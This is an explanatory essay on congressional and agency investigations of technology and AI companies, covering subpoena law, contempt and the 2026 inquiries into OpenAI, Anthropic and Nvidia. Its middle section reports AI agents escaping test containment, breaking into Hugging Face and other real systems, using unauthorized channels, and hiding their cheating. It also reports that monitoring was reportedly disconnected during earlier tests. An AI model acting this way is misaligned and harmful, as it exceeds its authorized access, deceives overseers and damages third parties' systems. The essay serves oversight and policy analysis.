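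There is also evidence against Jordan's account of the facts. In an October 2025 letter to YouTube's chief executive, the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) quoted a YouTube vice president whom the committee had interviewed that June. The vice president could not recall officials pressuring them or their team to do their jobs in a specific way. A second vice president agreed. This testimony may not contradict Alphabet's letter, because officials could have pressured people elsewhere in the company, though Android Authority's *YouTube execs flat-out deny claims Biden admin pushed for censorship* (2025) treated such testimony as a flat contradiction. Alphabet had also written that it "continued to develop and enforce its policies independently", which suggests that any pressure had little effect.

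Jordan defends the demands by arguing that Congress can't protect speech without knowing who has been pressuring the companies. That argument would probably have been enough to defeat a court challenge from a company, because under *Eastland* neither the committee's motives nor a failure to find anything would have invalidated a subpoena. YouTube's policy change doesn't help the critics much either, because it shows what Alphabet did after months of investigation, while a judge would ask whether the records could help Congress write a law.

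Critics could make a stronger argument from the committee's actions than from its motives. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats against private companies to punish or suppress someone else's speech. If a committee chair told a developer to make its chatbot friendlier to one party or face contempt, the developer would have a serious First Amendment claim. Under *Eastland*, though, it would probably have to raise the claim as a defense after refusing to comply, and it would need evidence of the threat. The February subpoenas demanded records and did not order anyone to change a policy.

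### Why the companies cooperated

The thousands of documents that companies handed over suggest that large technology companies will usually comply with a House subpoena, even one they could contest in part. They had reason to take Jordan seriously, because in July 2023 he scheduled a committee vote to hold Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in contempt and suspended it after the company handed over more records. The committee's index for 2026 lists contempt threats against ActBlue, which processes donations to Democrats, and the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, but none against an AI company through July.

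But the companies also stood to gain from the foreign inquiry. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) noted that X had fought foreign takedown orders and that Meta wanted "the support of the U.S. government" against foreign regulators. It also said the subpoenas were necessary so that companies could disclose documents "without interference by foreign governments". The subpoenas were at least partly friendly, since documents about a regulator's demands can make a company look like the victim.

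A developer's internal tests would be riskier to hand over, because they might show that the company released a model despite its own staff's warnings. Backpage, which also had records of its own conduct to hide, produced very little until a judge ordered it to comply. AI developers have better reputations to protect than Backpage did, and may prefer negotiating what they produce to fighting in public. Even so, their cooperation with Jordan is weak evidence that they would voluntarily hand over their worst test results.

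Alphabet's letter is also a warning for investigators. The company's lawyer wrote it after months of negotiation with Jordan, a hostile chairman, and Jordan could quote from it while Masnick read the same sentences as a denial. If a committee accepts a similar letter about AI safety without getting the underlying records and interviewing the staff who did the work, it may learn mostly what the company thinks the chair wants to hear.

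### The same request from a Democratic chair

Jordan himself refused a subpoena from the congressional committee that investigated the 6 January attack. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, counted at least 91 subpoenas that he later issued to others (*Despite Defying His Own Lawful Subpoena*). Politicians of both parties tend to take a wider view of the subpoena power when they hold it. In August 2026 House Democrats could only send OpenAI a list of 23 questions (Stanciuc 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). From January they will be able to use the same methods as Jordan.

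The March 2025 request is the easiest to copy. A Democratic chair could change the dates to cover the period since 20 January 2025 and ask what the Trump administration has told developers about their models' output. The chair could also ask whether any company altered a model to satisfy President Trump's executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Hageman's bill could even supply the legislative purpose, because it applies to federal employees under any president. The tracker by Hendrix and Jackson has a heading for "White House and industry ties".

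Jordan's requests set no legal precedent, since no judge has approved them, and a company that answered one chair can still object to the next. But a developer that gave Republicans its internal messages about government contacts would find it awkward to tell Democrats that Congress has no right to the same category of records. It would also be awkward for Republicans who defended a request to sixteen companies for five years of records to call a narrower one a fishing expedition.

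## The 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic after their models breached outside systems

Jim Jordan mostly asked AI companies what governments had said to them. In the summer of 2026, other members of Congress asked for records about the misconduct of the companies' own models, which the companies had more reason to protect. OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and reported on 30 July that in three tests, Claude models had entered real systems after being told they were in a simulation. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, which gives these figures, noted that no regulator had caught any of the incidents. Most of what Congress knew in early August came from the companies' blog posts.

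### Letters without legal force

Members of Congress responded with voluntary requests, of which these were the most detailed:

| Date in 2026 | Who asked | What they wanted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Leaders of a House Homeland Security subcommittee | A briefing from OpenAI | None |
| 10 August | 29 House members | OpenAI's logs and answers to 23 questions | 24 August |
| 10 August | 22 House members | Anthropic's logs and answers to similar questions | 24 August |
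| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal | OpenAI's answers to seven questions | 24 September |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley | OpenAI's answers to 16 questions, and a wide range of documents | 1 October |

The briefing request was bipartisan. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat, announced their letter on 3 August. They wrote that they wanted to understand the limits of security guardrails, how developers could make their testing environments safer, and how to make the process more transparent (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They did not mention a bill, and *McGrain* does not require one.

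A briefing suits a committee that doesn't yet know which documents to request, but staff leave it with only their notes.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, organized the three letters of 10 August. In one, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. The nineteen signers wanted to know what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. As members of the minority, they could not schedule a hearing themselves.

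The letter to OpenAI was much more specific. According to the text released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), the members wanted to know, among other things:

- how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorized limits, and whom OpenAI had told
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, who had decided, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test
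- what instructions and scoring incentives the models had received, and what their recorded reasoning showed
- whether anyone had warned the company of the risk
- what OpenAI still did not know about the incident

A subpoena could not have compelled everything the letter requested. The members asked OpenAI to promise that nothing similar would happen again and to release the logs to the public. A committee can order a company to produce documents and its executives to testify, but it can't order the company to make a promise. The committee would receive the logs itself and then have to decide whether publishing them was safe. It would also have to rewrite many of the questions as requests for documents, because a document subpoena ordinarily does not require a company to write new explanations.

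The members wanted Congress to "put federal guardrails into place", which is a legislative purpose, but they also wanted an investigation of "OpenAI's culpability", which sounds more like a prosecutor's purpose. If a committee issued a subpoena for both reasons, the second would probably not invalidate it, judging by the Republican National Committee's case.

### What the companies answered

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. Casar (2026) responded two days later, complaining that the company had not released the logs and had largely referred him to material that was already public. That material included a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, and an investigation by two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

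Casar listed nine points on which he considered the reply incomplete. OpenAI had not counted the times its models had reached the internet without permission, although a footnote mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". It also had not addressed reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, explained how it had classified the models, or said whether it had told law enforcement about the breach.

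Casar considered Anthropic's response no better. According to the Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), the company had also kept its logs private and had not fully answered most of the questions. Casar particularly wanted to know how often models used inside Anthropic had exceeded their authority and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. He gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full.

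Casar was not neutral about these replies, since he was about to sponsor a bill to pause the development of advanced AI. But his criticism was useful because it identified specific facts that were missing. Several of these, such as the classification of a model and the date of the decision, are probably in short documents that OpenAI could find easily.

The companies' public accounts were a poor substitute for the records. Casar wrote that METR and Redwood had received six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. A week later Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had given the two groups data on a single week. Because their accounts of what the outside investigators had seen differed, the two members of Congress were poorly placed to judge how much the investigators had missed.

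Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had further reason to doubt that the disclosures were complete, because researchers had recently found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. In his letter (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026), he asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment, and for any recommendations from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that the company had rejected or not carried out. He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted the outside investigation.

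He connected these questions to his bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he said would require independent audits. Of the five letters, his has the clearest legislative purpose. If the existing investigation was too limited to explain what had happened, that would support making independent audits mandatory. The rejected recommendations would help Congress judge whether a company's internal safety committee can do an independent auditor's job.

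### Hawley's investigation

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, could make a more credible threat than Casar because he chaired a Senate subcommittee. Kapko reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) that he asked for internal communications, technical information and the reasons for decisions by OpenAI's leaders. He also wanted documents on the company's policies and procedures more broadly, Solender and Curi reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

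He accused OpenAI of being "reckless" because it had kept testing after staff learned that agents had misbehaved. According to the company's own report of 26 August, as described in Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026), an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and going online without permission in late May. OpenAI said staff did not understand the implications at the time. The company resumed cybersecurity tests in July. Casar had pointed out that OpenAI's security systems also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that evaluations continued each time. OpenAI's security team did not connect unusual activity to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July.

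Hawley's charge depends on how the staff interpreted these warnings and who decided to continue. Messages from those weeks might establish this, but a published timeline can't. The messages could show that a manager overruled someone who had recognized the danger, or that several competent people honestly misread the evidence. The second finding would be at least as useful for legislation, because a law that only punished recklessness would not prevent honest mistakes.

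Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. Press accounts of his letter do not identify the details, but Casar's list gives some idea of what the public record lacked. He noted that both OpenAI's report and METR's described the instructions and scoring incentives given to the models but did not reproduce them. OpenAI could have had good reasons for some omissions, such as keeping attackers from learning about a security flaw. A committee with a subpoena could ask for the unredacted report and read the sensitive passages in a secure room.

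Hawley's letter gave more than one purpose. He wrote that the American people "deserve to know the details", which on its own resembles the exposure that Chief Justice Warren criticized in *Watkins*. But he also asked Altman who would be liable "when AI goes rogue", a question Congress could answer by statute. Hawley had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with Blumenthal in 2025, so he too could point to a bill that the records would inform.

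OpenAI told reporters that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Neither side seems to have made public any answer or documents OpenAI may have sent Hawley. On 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). If OpenAI agreed, a committee could later ask those agencies for the material.

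### A hearing without OpenAI

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, the day before the documents were due. He announced that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to testify, but this was not contempt because Altman had only been invited.

The senators heard from outsiders instead, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that roughly 700 had helped compromise Hugging Face. He added that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many such incidents.

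Painter's testimony gave the senators far more detail than they would have had in July, but he knew only what OpenAI had let METR see. He could not tell them what OpenAI's executives had said to one another. Subpoenaing METR or Redwood might have been quicker for the subcommittee than fighting OpenAI, but it would have had the same limit.

Hawley used the hearing to promote a forthcoming bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). This gave him a much more specific legislative purpose than the one in his letter. In a civil suit to enforce a subpoena, he could have relied on that later explanation, as the House Oversight Committee did in *Mazars*.

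As of early December 2026, no committee appears to have subpoenaed OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents, though a committee can issue a subpoena without announcing it.

### Could a disaster-management subcommittee compel the records?

Hawley chaired the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, part of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. None of these subjects obviously covers a software company's internal tests, but disaster management comes closest. Hawley asked in his letter what would happen if agents broke into banks, utilities or other critical infrastructure, and an attack that cut off a city's water would be a disaster. At the hearing, an executive of the industrial security company Dragos described how an attacker had used an AI system in a failed attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico.

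That connection would support questions about how OpenAI lost control of its agents and how quickly it could have stopped them. It would give weaker support to a request covering the company's policies in general. OpenAI could cite *Rumely* to argue that the Senate had never authorized the subcommittee to examine those policies, and *Gojack* to demand proof that the full committee had assigned the subcommittee that task.

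The full committee has a stronger claim. One of its subcommittees subpoenaed Backpage under a Senate resolution that covered crime affecting national safety, including computer fraud. The Senate has for many years repeated this language in its committee funding resolutions, which allow the committee, or any subcommittee it has duly authorized, to investigate such crime and issue subpoenas. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers fits this description well, even if no human intended the break-in. Hawley would still need to show that his own subcommittee, and not only the one that subpoenaed Backpage, had the necessary authorization.

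The full committee's chair can issue a subpoena without a vote. The committee's rules have traditionally let subcommittees adopt their own subpoena procedures, provided they notify the full committee's leaders first, so Hawley may have had the power to issue one himself. But a subpoena signed by Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the full committee, would have been much harder to challenge.

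Another possible route for Hawley was a Judiciary subcommittee on crime. As its chair in 2025, he had asked OpenAI and four other companies for documents on their chatbots, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). A subpoena about unauthorized access to computers would arguably fit that subcommittee's work better than it fits disaster management.

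The House Oversight Committee would have had little trouble with jurisdiction. Its chairman, James Comer of Kentucky, wrote to Altman in May 2026 about conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers, and cited the House rule under which the committee claims authority to investigate any matter (Comer 2026). The Democrat who takes over in January will be able to cite the same rule, if the House keeps it, and could turn Casar's questions into a subpoena. In the Senate, Hawley will lose his chairmanship when the majority changes, but Kim or Blumenthal may be able to continue the inquiry.

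### The agencies that used compulsory process

While Congress was sending letters, two law-enforcement agencies issued orders. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. One possible basis for the subpoena is SB 53, which lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own published safety framework. The attorney general also enforces California's general consumer-protection laws.

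The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry during the summer. In mid-October its spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI about possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas were technically civil investigative demands, which are compulsory orders agencies use in civil investigations.

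The FTC's demands, each 50 pages long, sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, Curi reported in *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in probe* (2026). On 26 October, the same day Anthropic was presenting its planned share offering to investors, the agency also demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic had warned those investors that it would probably keep attracting disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on it appeared to confirm the warning. However, the evidence that the FTC singled out Anthropic is thin. The agency said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, though it did not name them.

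By mid-October, two weeks after Hawley's deadline, the FTC had demanded some of the same kinds of records. The companies could not treat these demands as voluntary, because the FTC could ask a federal judge to order them to comply if they refused.

### Enforcing a law and writing one

An agency with a law-enforcement purpose investigates whether someone broke an existing law. The FTC's main statute forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, which is probably why the agency asked for marketing materials along with incident records. If a developer advertised careful testing while its staff knew the tests were unsafe, it may have deceived its customers. The FTC can then seek an order requiring the company to change its behavior, and in some cases it can also seek money.

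A committee with a legislative purpose investigates to decide what the law should be. It doesn't need to suspect anyone of wrongdoing, and it could demand OpenAI's incident records even if the company had obeyed every law, because a new law might be needed. It can then publish a report, propose a bill or refer evidence to prosecutors, but it cannot punish the conduct it uncovered.

The same e-mail can serve both law enforcement and lawmaking. If an OpenAI engineer warned in May that the agents might attack another company, the California attorney general might use the warning to show that OpenAI had ignored a known risk. Hawley could use it to decide whether the law should require victims to prove carelessness. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the subcommittee that criminal laws are poorly suited to autonomous systems because they traditionally require proof of human intent. He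 urged senators to consider strict liability, or liability without proof of fault, when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

The companies also have different protections against agency demands than against congressional subpoenas. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency's demand must concern a subject within the agency's authority, be reasonably definite and seek reasonably relevant information. These limits are loose, and the Court allowed an agency to investigate merely to satisfy itself that a company was obeying the law. But a company can put its objections to a judge before it faces punishment for refusing. Under *Eastland*, the recipient of a congressional subpoena usually can't do that unless the chamber sues.

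The committee can also investigate a broader range of subjects than the FTC, even though the FTC acted first. The FTC might struggle to explain what an unreleased model's behavior in a private test had to do with consumers if the test harmed nobody and the company had made no claims about it. Congress could study the same test because it might regulate such models before they reach the market.

### Why a parallel investigation does not bar Congress

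OpenAI would probably ask a committee in 2027 to wait until the FTC and California finish their inquiries. It might also cite a private lawsuit over the breach. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

*Hutcheson v. United States* (1962) is the best answer to this objection. Maurice Hutcheson was president of the carpenters' union, and Indiana had indicted him in a bribery case over land for a highway. In 1958 a Senate committee investigating corruption in unions asked whether he had used union money to interfere with the state's case. He refused to answer, arguing that the questions denied him due process because Indiana could use his answers at trial. He did not claim the privilege against self-incrimination.

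The Supreme Court upheld his contempt conviction by four votes to two. Justice Harlan accepted that the answers might have helped the prosecutors but found that the committee had its own reason to ask. Congress was considering how to protect union members' money, and a union president's use of it for his own defense or for bribes would be good evidence that they needed protection. Harlan wrote that a committee engaged in a legitimate inquiry "need not grind to a halt" whenever an answer might harm the witness in another proceeding. His opinion represented the views of only three of the justices in the majority, but it followed *Sinclair*, in which a full Court had rejected much the same argument.

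OpenAI's position would be weaker than that of Hutcheson, who faced prison, because OpenAI faces civil inquiries and, as a company, has no privilege against self-incrimination. The committee would still need a legislative reason of its own. If its chair said the only aim was to collect evidence for California's attorney general, OpenAI could invoke the rule that Congress is not a law-enforcement agency. If the chair also wanted to know whether SB 53 should become a model for federal law, the subpoena would probably survive that objection.

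An engineer who reasonably fears prosecution could invoke the privilege against self-incrimination and decline to answer a committee's questions, although the company would still have to produce its records. Blumenthal's letter said the breach of other companies "could be considered a federal crime". In 1964, two years after *Hutcheson*, the Supreme Court extended the privilege so that witnesses before a federal body could also refuse to give answers that might support a state prosecution.

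Congress can overcome an employee's refusal to testify by obtaining a court order that grants immunity, but this can ruin a prosecution. After Oliver North testified under immunity about the Iran-Contra affair, a secret arms-sales scheme of the 1980s, the D.C. Circuit set aside his convictions in 1990 because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. A committee may therefore postpone an interview at a prosecutor's request if it decides that the prosecution matters more than its own inquiry, but a company can't insist on a delay.

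Congress must also avoid pressuring the FTC over a pending case. In *Pillsbury Co. v. FTC* (1966), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order because senators had questioned the commission's chairman too aggressively about a case the commission was still deciding. If a committee pressed the FTC to rule against Anthropic, the company could have grounds to challenge the result. Asking Anthropic for its documents would not create that problem.

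A committee might get many of the documents from the FTC, as Representative Moss did in *Ashland Oil*. The FTC must now immediately notify the company of the request if the company has marked the information as confidential. But the agency's files would mainly contain what it had requested for a consumer-protection case. The committee might still have to subpoena the developer for records of how it decided to continue a dangerous test.

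## Nvidia in 2026: the threat of a subpoena, and what happens when a company refuses

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, turned down an invitation to testify before the Senate three months before Sam Altman declined to testify to Josh Hawley's subcommittee. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted Huang to explain under oath how Nvidia's AI chips were reaching China. According to TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*, he offered senators a tour of the company's headquarters instead. Warren was in the minority and could not compel him to testify.

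Less than six months later, Huang answered House members' questions under oath for nearly twelve hours. He still had not received a subpoena, but this time three committee chairmen had threatened him with one.

### From a letter to a sworn interview

The chairmen were investigating Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and officials were examining whether Megaspeed had helped get around the restrictions. In November it became public that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He has said he does not believe she is a spy. A Justice Department official said in December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

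House Republicans first asked Huang for a closed-door briefing. ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that on 10 November Brian Mast, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, said he was prepared to issue a subpoena if Huang did not respond by the next day. Huang resigned on 11 November. On 12 November, Mast and the chairmen of the China and Intelligence committees wrote again to Huang, and to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, seeking to interview Huang on 1 December and Teter on 2 December. According to the Indian news agency IANS (*US*, 2026), they required written acceptance by 8 p.m. on 13 November, "or a subpoena will be issued".

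The letters were still voluntary requests, but most House chairs can issue a subpoena without a vote, so the threat was credible in a way that Warren's invitation was not. Resigning did not protect Huang, because a committee can subpoena a former executive as easily as a current one. On 17 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) announced that both men had "voluntarily agreed" to the interviews. By 1 December Huang was chief executive again, after what ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026) called an unusual push from President Trump.

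Huang would have had little chance of defeating a subpoena by arguing that it lacked a legislative purpose. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) connects the inquiry to four named bills that the chairmen wanted Congress to add to its annual defense legislation. Congress has clear authority over exports, and Megaspeed was an obvious case study in how the current controls were working.

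### What lawmakers learned

In 2025, when he was not under oath, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In the closed interview, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He went further at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he admitted he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export laws.

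Some of this was useful for legislation. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had developed software to help verify where its chips were, but that some customers and countries might not accept it. One of the chairmen's four bills, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to include location verification. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) also highlighted his agreement that advanced chip sales need strong licensing rules.

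The House members were much less satisfied with his answers about Megaspeed. He did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold it, how much revenue the sales had brought in, what checks Nvidia had made, or why the sales had stopped. The chairmen published the transcript on 4 December and counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reported that Mast accused him of "willful blindness". John Moolenaar, the China committee's chairman, had hoped he would be "more transparent".

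The count doesn't show that Huang was hiding anything, since the head of a very large company may not know the sales figures for one customer. He repeatedly referred the committees to Teter, who was responsible for export compliance and gave more specific answers the next day. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter testified that he had ordered Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed in October 2025. He also said that a Commerce Department official had sent him proposed security conditions for selling a particular chip to China, and that he had shown them to Chinese companies, which suggested edits. A committee investigating an AI developer might also learn more from the head of its testing team than from its chief executive.

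The chairmen had asked for interviews, and their announcements do not mention any documents from Nvidia. The company's sales records would presumably have contained answers to several of the questions that Huang could not answer. His messages may be harder to recover, because he testified that he routinely deletes them. At the Senate hearing, Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, demanded that Nvidia preserve its records, which put the company on notice. Anyone who corruptly destroys documents to obstruct a congressional inquiry risks up to five years in prison, a much heavier penalty than the one for contempt.

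The chairmen also drew attention to a question about whether Huang had had other extramarital affairs since 2023. His relationship with a Megaspeed executive was plainly pertinent to an inquiry into Megaspeed, but other relationships were not, unless the committee could explain the connection. It might have said it was considering rules for executives with security clearances, who could be vulnerable to blackmail. If Huang had refused to answer, appearing voluntarily might not have protected him from a contempt charge. In *Sinclair*, the Supreme Court read the contempt statute as covering witnesses who appear without a summons, though it is less clear that this applies to an interview outside a formal hearing.

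More subpoenas may follow. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas to Nvidia's board. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reported that the Banking Committee had authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear at a hearing on 17 December. Gregory Meeks, the New York Democrat in line to replace Mast in January, said of the House inquiry, "This is only the beginning."

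### Criminal contempt

If Huang had defied a subpoena, the chairmen could have sought his prosecution under an 1857 law, now sections 192 and 194 of title 2 of the United States Code. Section 192 makes it a misdemeanor to willfully ignore a congressional summons for testimony or papers, or to refuse to answer a pertinent question. The penalty is one to twelve months in jail and a fine. Later sentencing law raised the usual maximum fine to $100,000 for a person and $200,000 for an organization.

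Under Section 194, the committee reports the refusal to its chamber, which votes on whether to refer the witness for prosecution. If the chamber votes to do so, the Speaker of the House or the president of the Senate certifies the facts to a U.S. attorney, normally the one for the District of Columbia, "whose duty it shall be" to bring the matter before a grand jury. But U.S. attorneys work for the Justice Department, which has long maintained that they can decide not to prosecute.

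The department's handling of the January 6 committee's referrals shows how much this discretion matters. On 23 September 2021, the committee subpoenaed Steve Bannon, who had stopped working as a White House adviser in 2017, and he gave it nothing. The House voted to refer him four weeks later, and a grand jury indicted him on 12 November. A jury convicted him in July 2022, and a judge sentenced him to four months in prison and a $6,500 fine. Bannon said he had followed his lawyer's advice, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2024 that this was no defense because "willfully" only means deliberately. He entered prison on 1 July 2024.

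Peter Navarro, Trump's former trade adviser, also refused to testify or produce documents. In April 2022 the House referred him and another former aide, Dan Scavino, for prosecution in the same resolution. The Justice Department charged Navarro but declined to charge Scavino or Mark Meadows, the last chief of staff of Trump's first term. Navarro was sentenced to four months in prison and fined $9,500. He entered prison in March 2024.

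Neither prosecution got the committee any evidence. A criminal sentence for contempt punishes the witness for refusing and ends whether or not he ever complies. About a week before his trial, Bannon offered to testify, but prosecutors went ahead, and he never testified to the committee.

After Trump returned to office, his Justice Department stopped supporting both convictions, though both men had already served their sentences. In August 2025 it told the D.C. Circuit that it would no longer defend Navarro's conviction. Judges there were still writing about his appeal in July 2026, two years after his release. In February 2026 the department asked to dismiss Bannon's case, and the Supreme Court then set aside the appeals court's decision so that the trial judge could consider the request.

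The third case involved Ralph de la Torre, who ran Steward Health Care, a hospital chain that filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. In July, the bipartisan Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions subpoenaed him to find out how the company's finances had affected patients. His lawyers said that the bankruptcy proceedings prevented him from discussing the company, and later that he was relying on the Fifth Amendment. He did not attend the hearing on 12 September.

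On 25 September the Senate unanimously referred de la Torre for prosecution, its first criminal contempt referral in more than fifty years. He announced his resignation from Steward within days and sued the committee's members, despite *Eastland*'s bar on injunctions. More than two years later, the Justice Department does not appear to have charged him with contempt. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring such a charge, so they could still charge him until September 2029.

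Those five years should also worry an AI developer. In 2027 a Democratic House could refer a company or its chief executive to a Justice Department that answers to President Trump. The department might well decline to prosecute an executive the president supports. During Huang's Senate testimony, Trump wrote that Huang should be allowed to continue his work if the government's investigation found nothing "important". A developer on bad terms with the White House would have less reason to expect leniency. Even a favored developer would risk prosecution by refusing, because prosecutors could still charge a 2027 refusal after a new president takes office in January 2029.

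The fine would mean little to a large AI company. But if the committee addresses the subpoena to an executive, as the Senate did with Backpage's Carl Ferrer, that executive could go to jail.

### Asking a judge to order compliance

A civil suit is a better way to get documents. Under section 1365 of title 28, the 1978 law behind the Backpage suit, the Senate can ask the federal district court in Washington to enforce a subpoena. If the judge agrees and the witness still refuses, the judge can hold the witness in contempt of court and impose jail or fines that continue until the witness complies. Daily fines can be high enough to matter even to a very rich company, while the criminal statute's one-time fine is too small to matter.

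The Senate could use this law to sue a private company such as Nvidia or OpenAI, or its directors, for defying a subpoena. The law does not cover federal officials who withhold information in an official capacity, so the Senate probably could not use it against Lutnick if he refused on the administration's behalf. A suit can continue into a new Congress if the Senate or the committee tells the court that it still wants the information.

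The hard part may be getting the Senate to sue. The full Senate normally has to approve the suit by resolution, and opponents can filibuster, so the resolution may need sixty votes. Democrats will have a majority in January but far fewer than sixty seats, so a committee that wants to enforce a subpoena against an AI developer will probably need a good number of Republican votes. No senator voted against suing Backpage. The committee that subpoenaed de la Torre also voted unanimously to recommend a civil suit against him, but the full Senate does not seem to have acted on it. Hawley's criticism of OpenAI and the Banking Committee's treatment of Huang suggest that Republican support is possible when the subject is security.

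The House can authorize a suit by a simple majority, but it has no statute like the Senate's. House committees have argued that the Constitution implies a right to sue. In 2008 a federal judge accepted this argument in a case about Harriet Miers, President George W. Bush's former White House counsel. In August 2020 a D.C. Circuit panel rejected it when the House Judiciary Committee sued Donald McGahn, who had held the same job under Trump. The panel noted that Congress had given the Senate, but not the House, a right to sue. The full appeals court set that decision aside when it agreed to rehear the case, but the parties settled before it could rule.

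Those suits were against people who had worked for a president, and were partly over whether judges should intervene between two branches of government. An AI developer could not raise that objection, but it could still argue, as the panel did, that Congress left the House out of the 1978 law. The House might win, since Congress may have left the question open, but the case could take a year or more. With Democrats in charge of both chambers, a House committee might do better to ask a Senate committee to subpoena the same records.

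### Arrest by the chamber

Each chamber also has inherent contempt, a power to punish witnesses without a prosecutor or a civil suit. It can send its sergeant-at-arms to arrest a witness, try him itself, and jail him until he complies. The House jailed Hallet Kilbourn this way in 1876, and the Senate had Mally Daugherty arrested in 1924.

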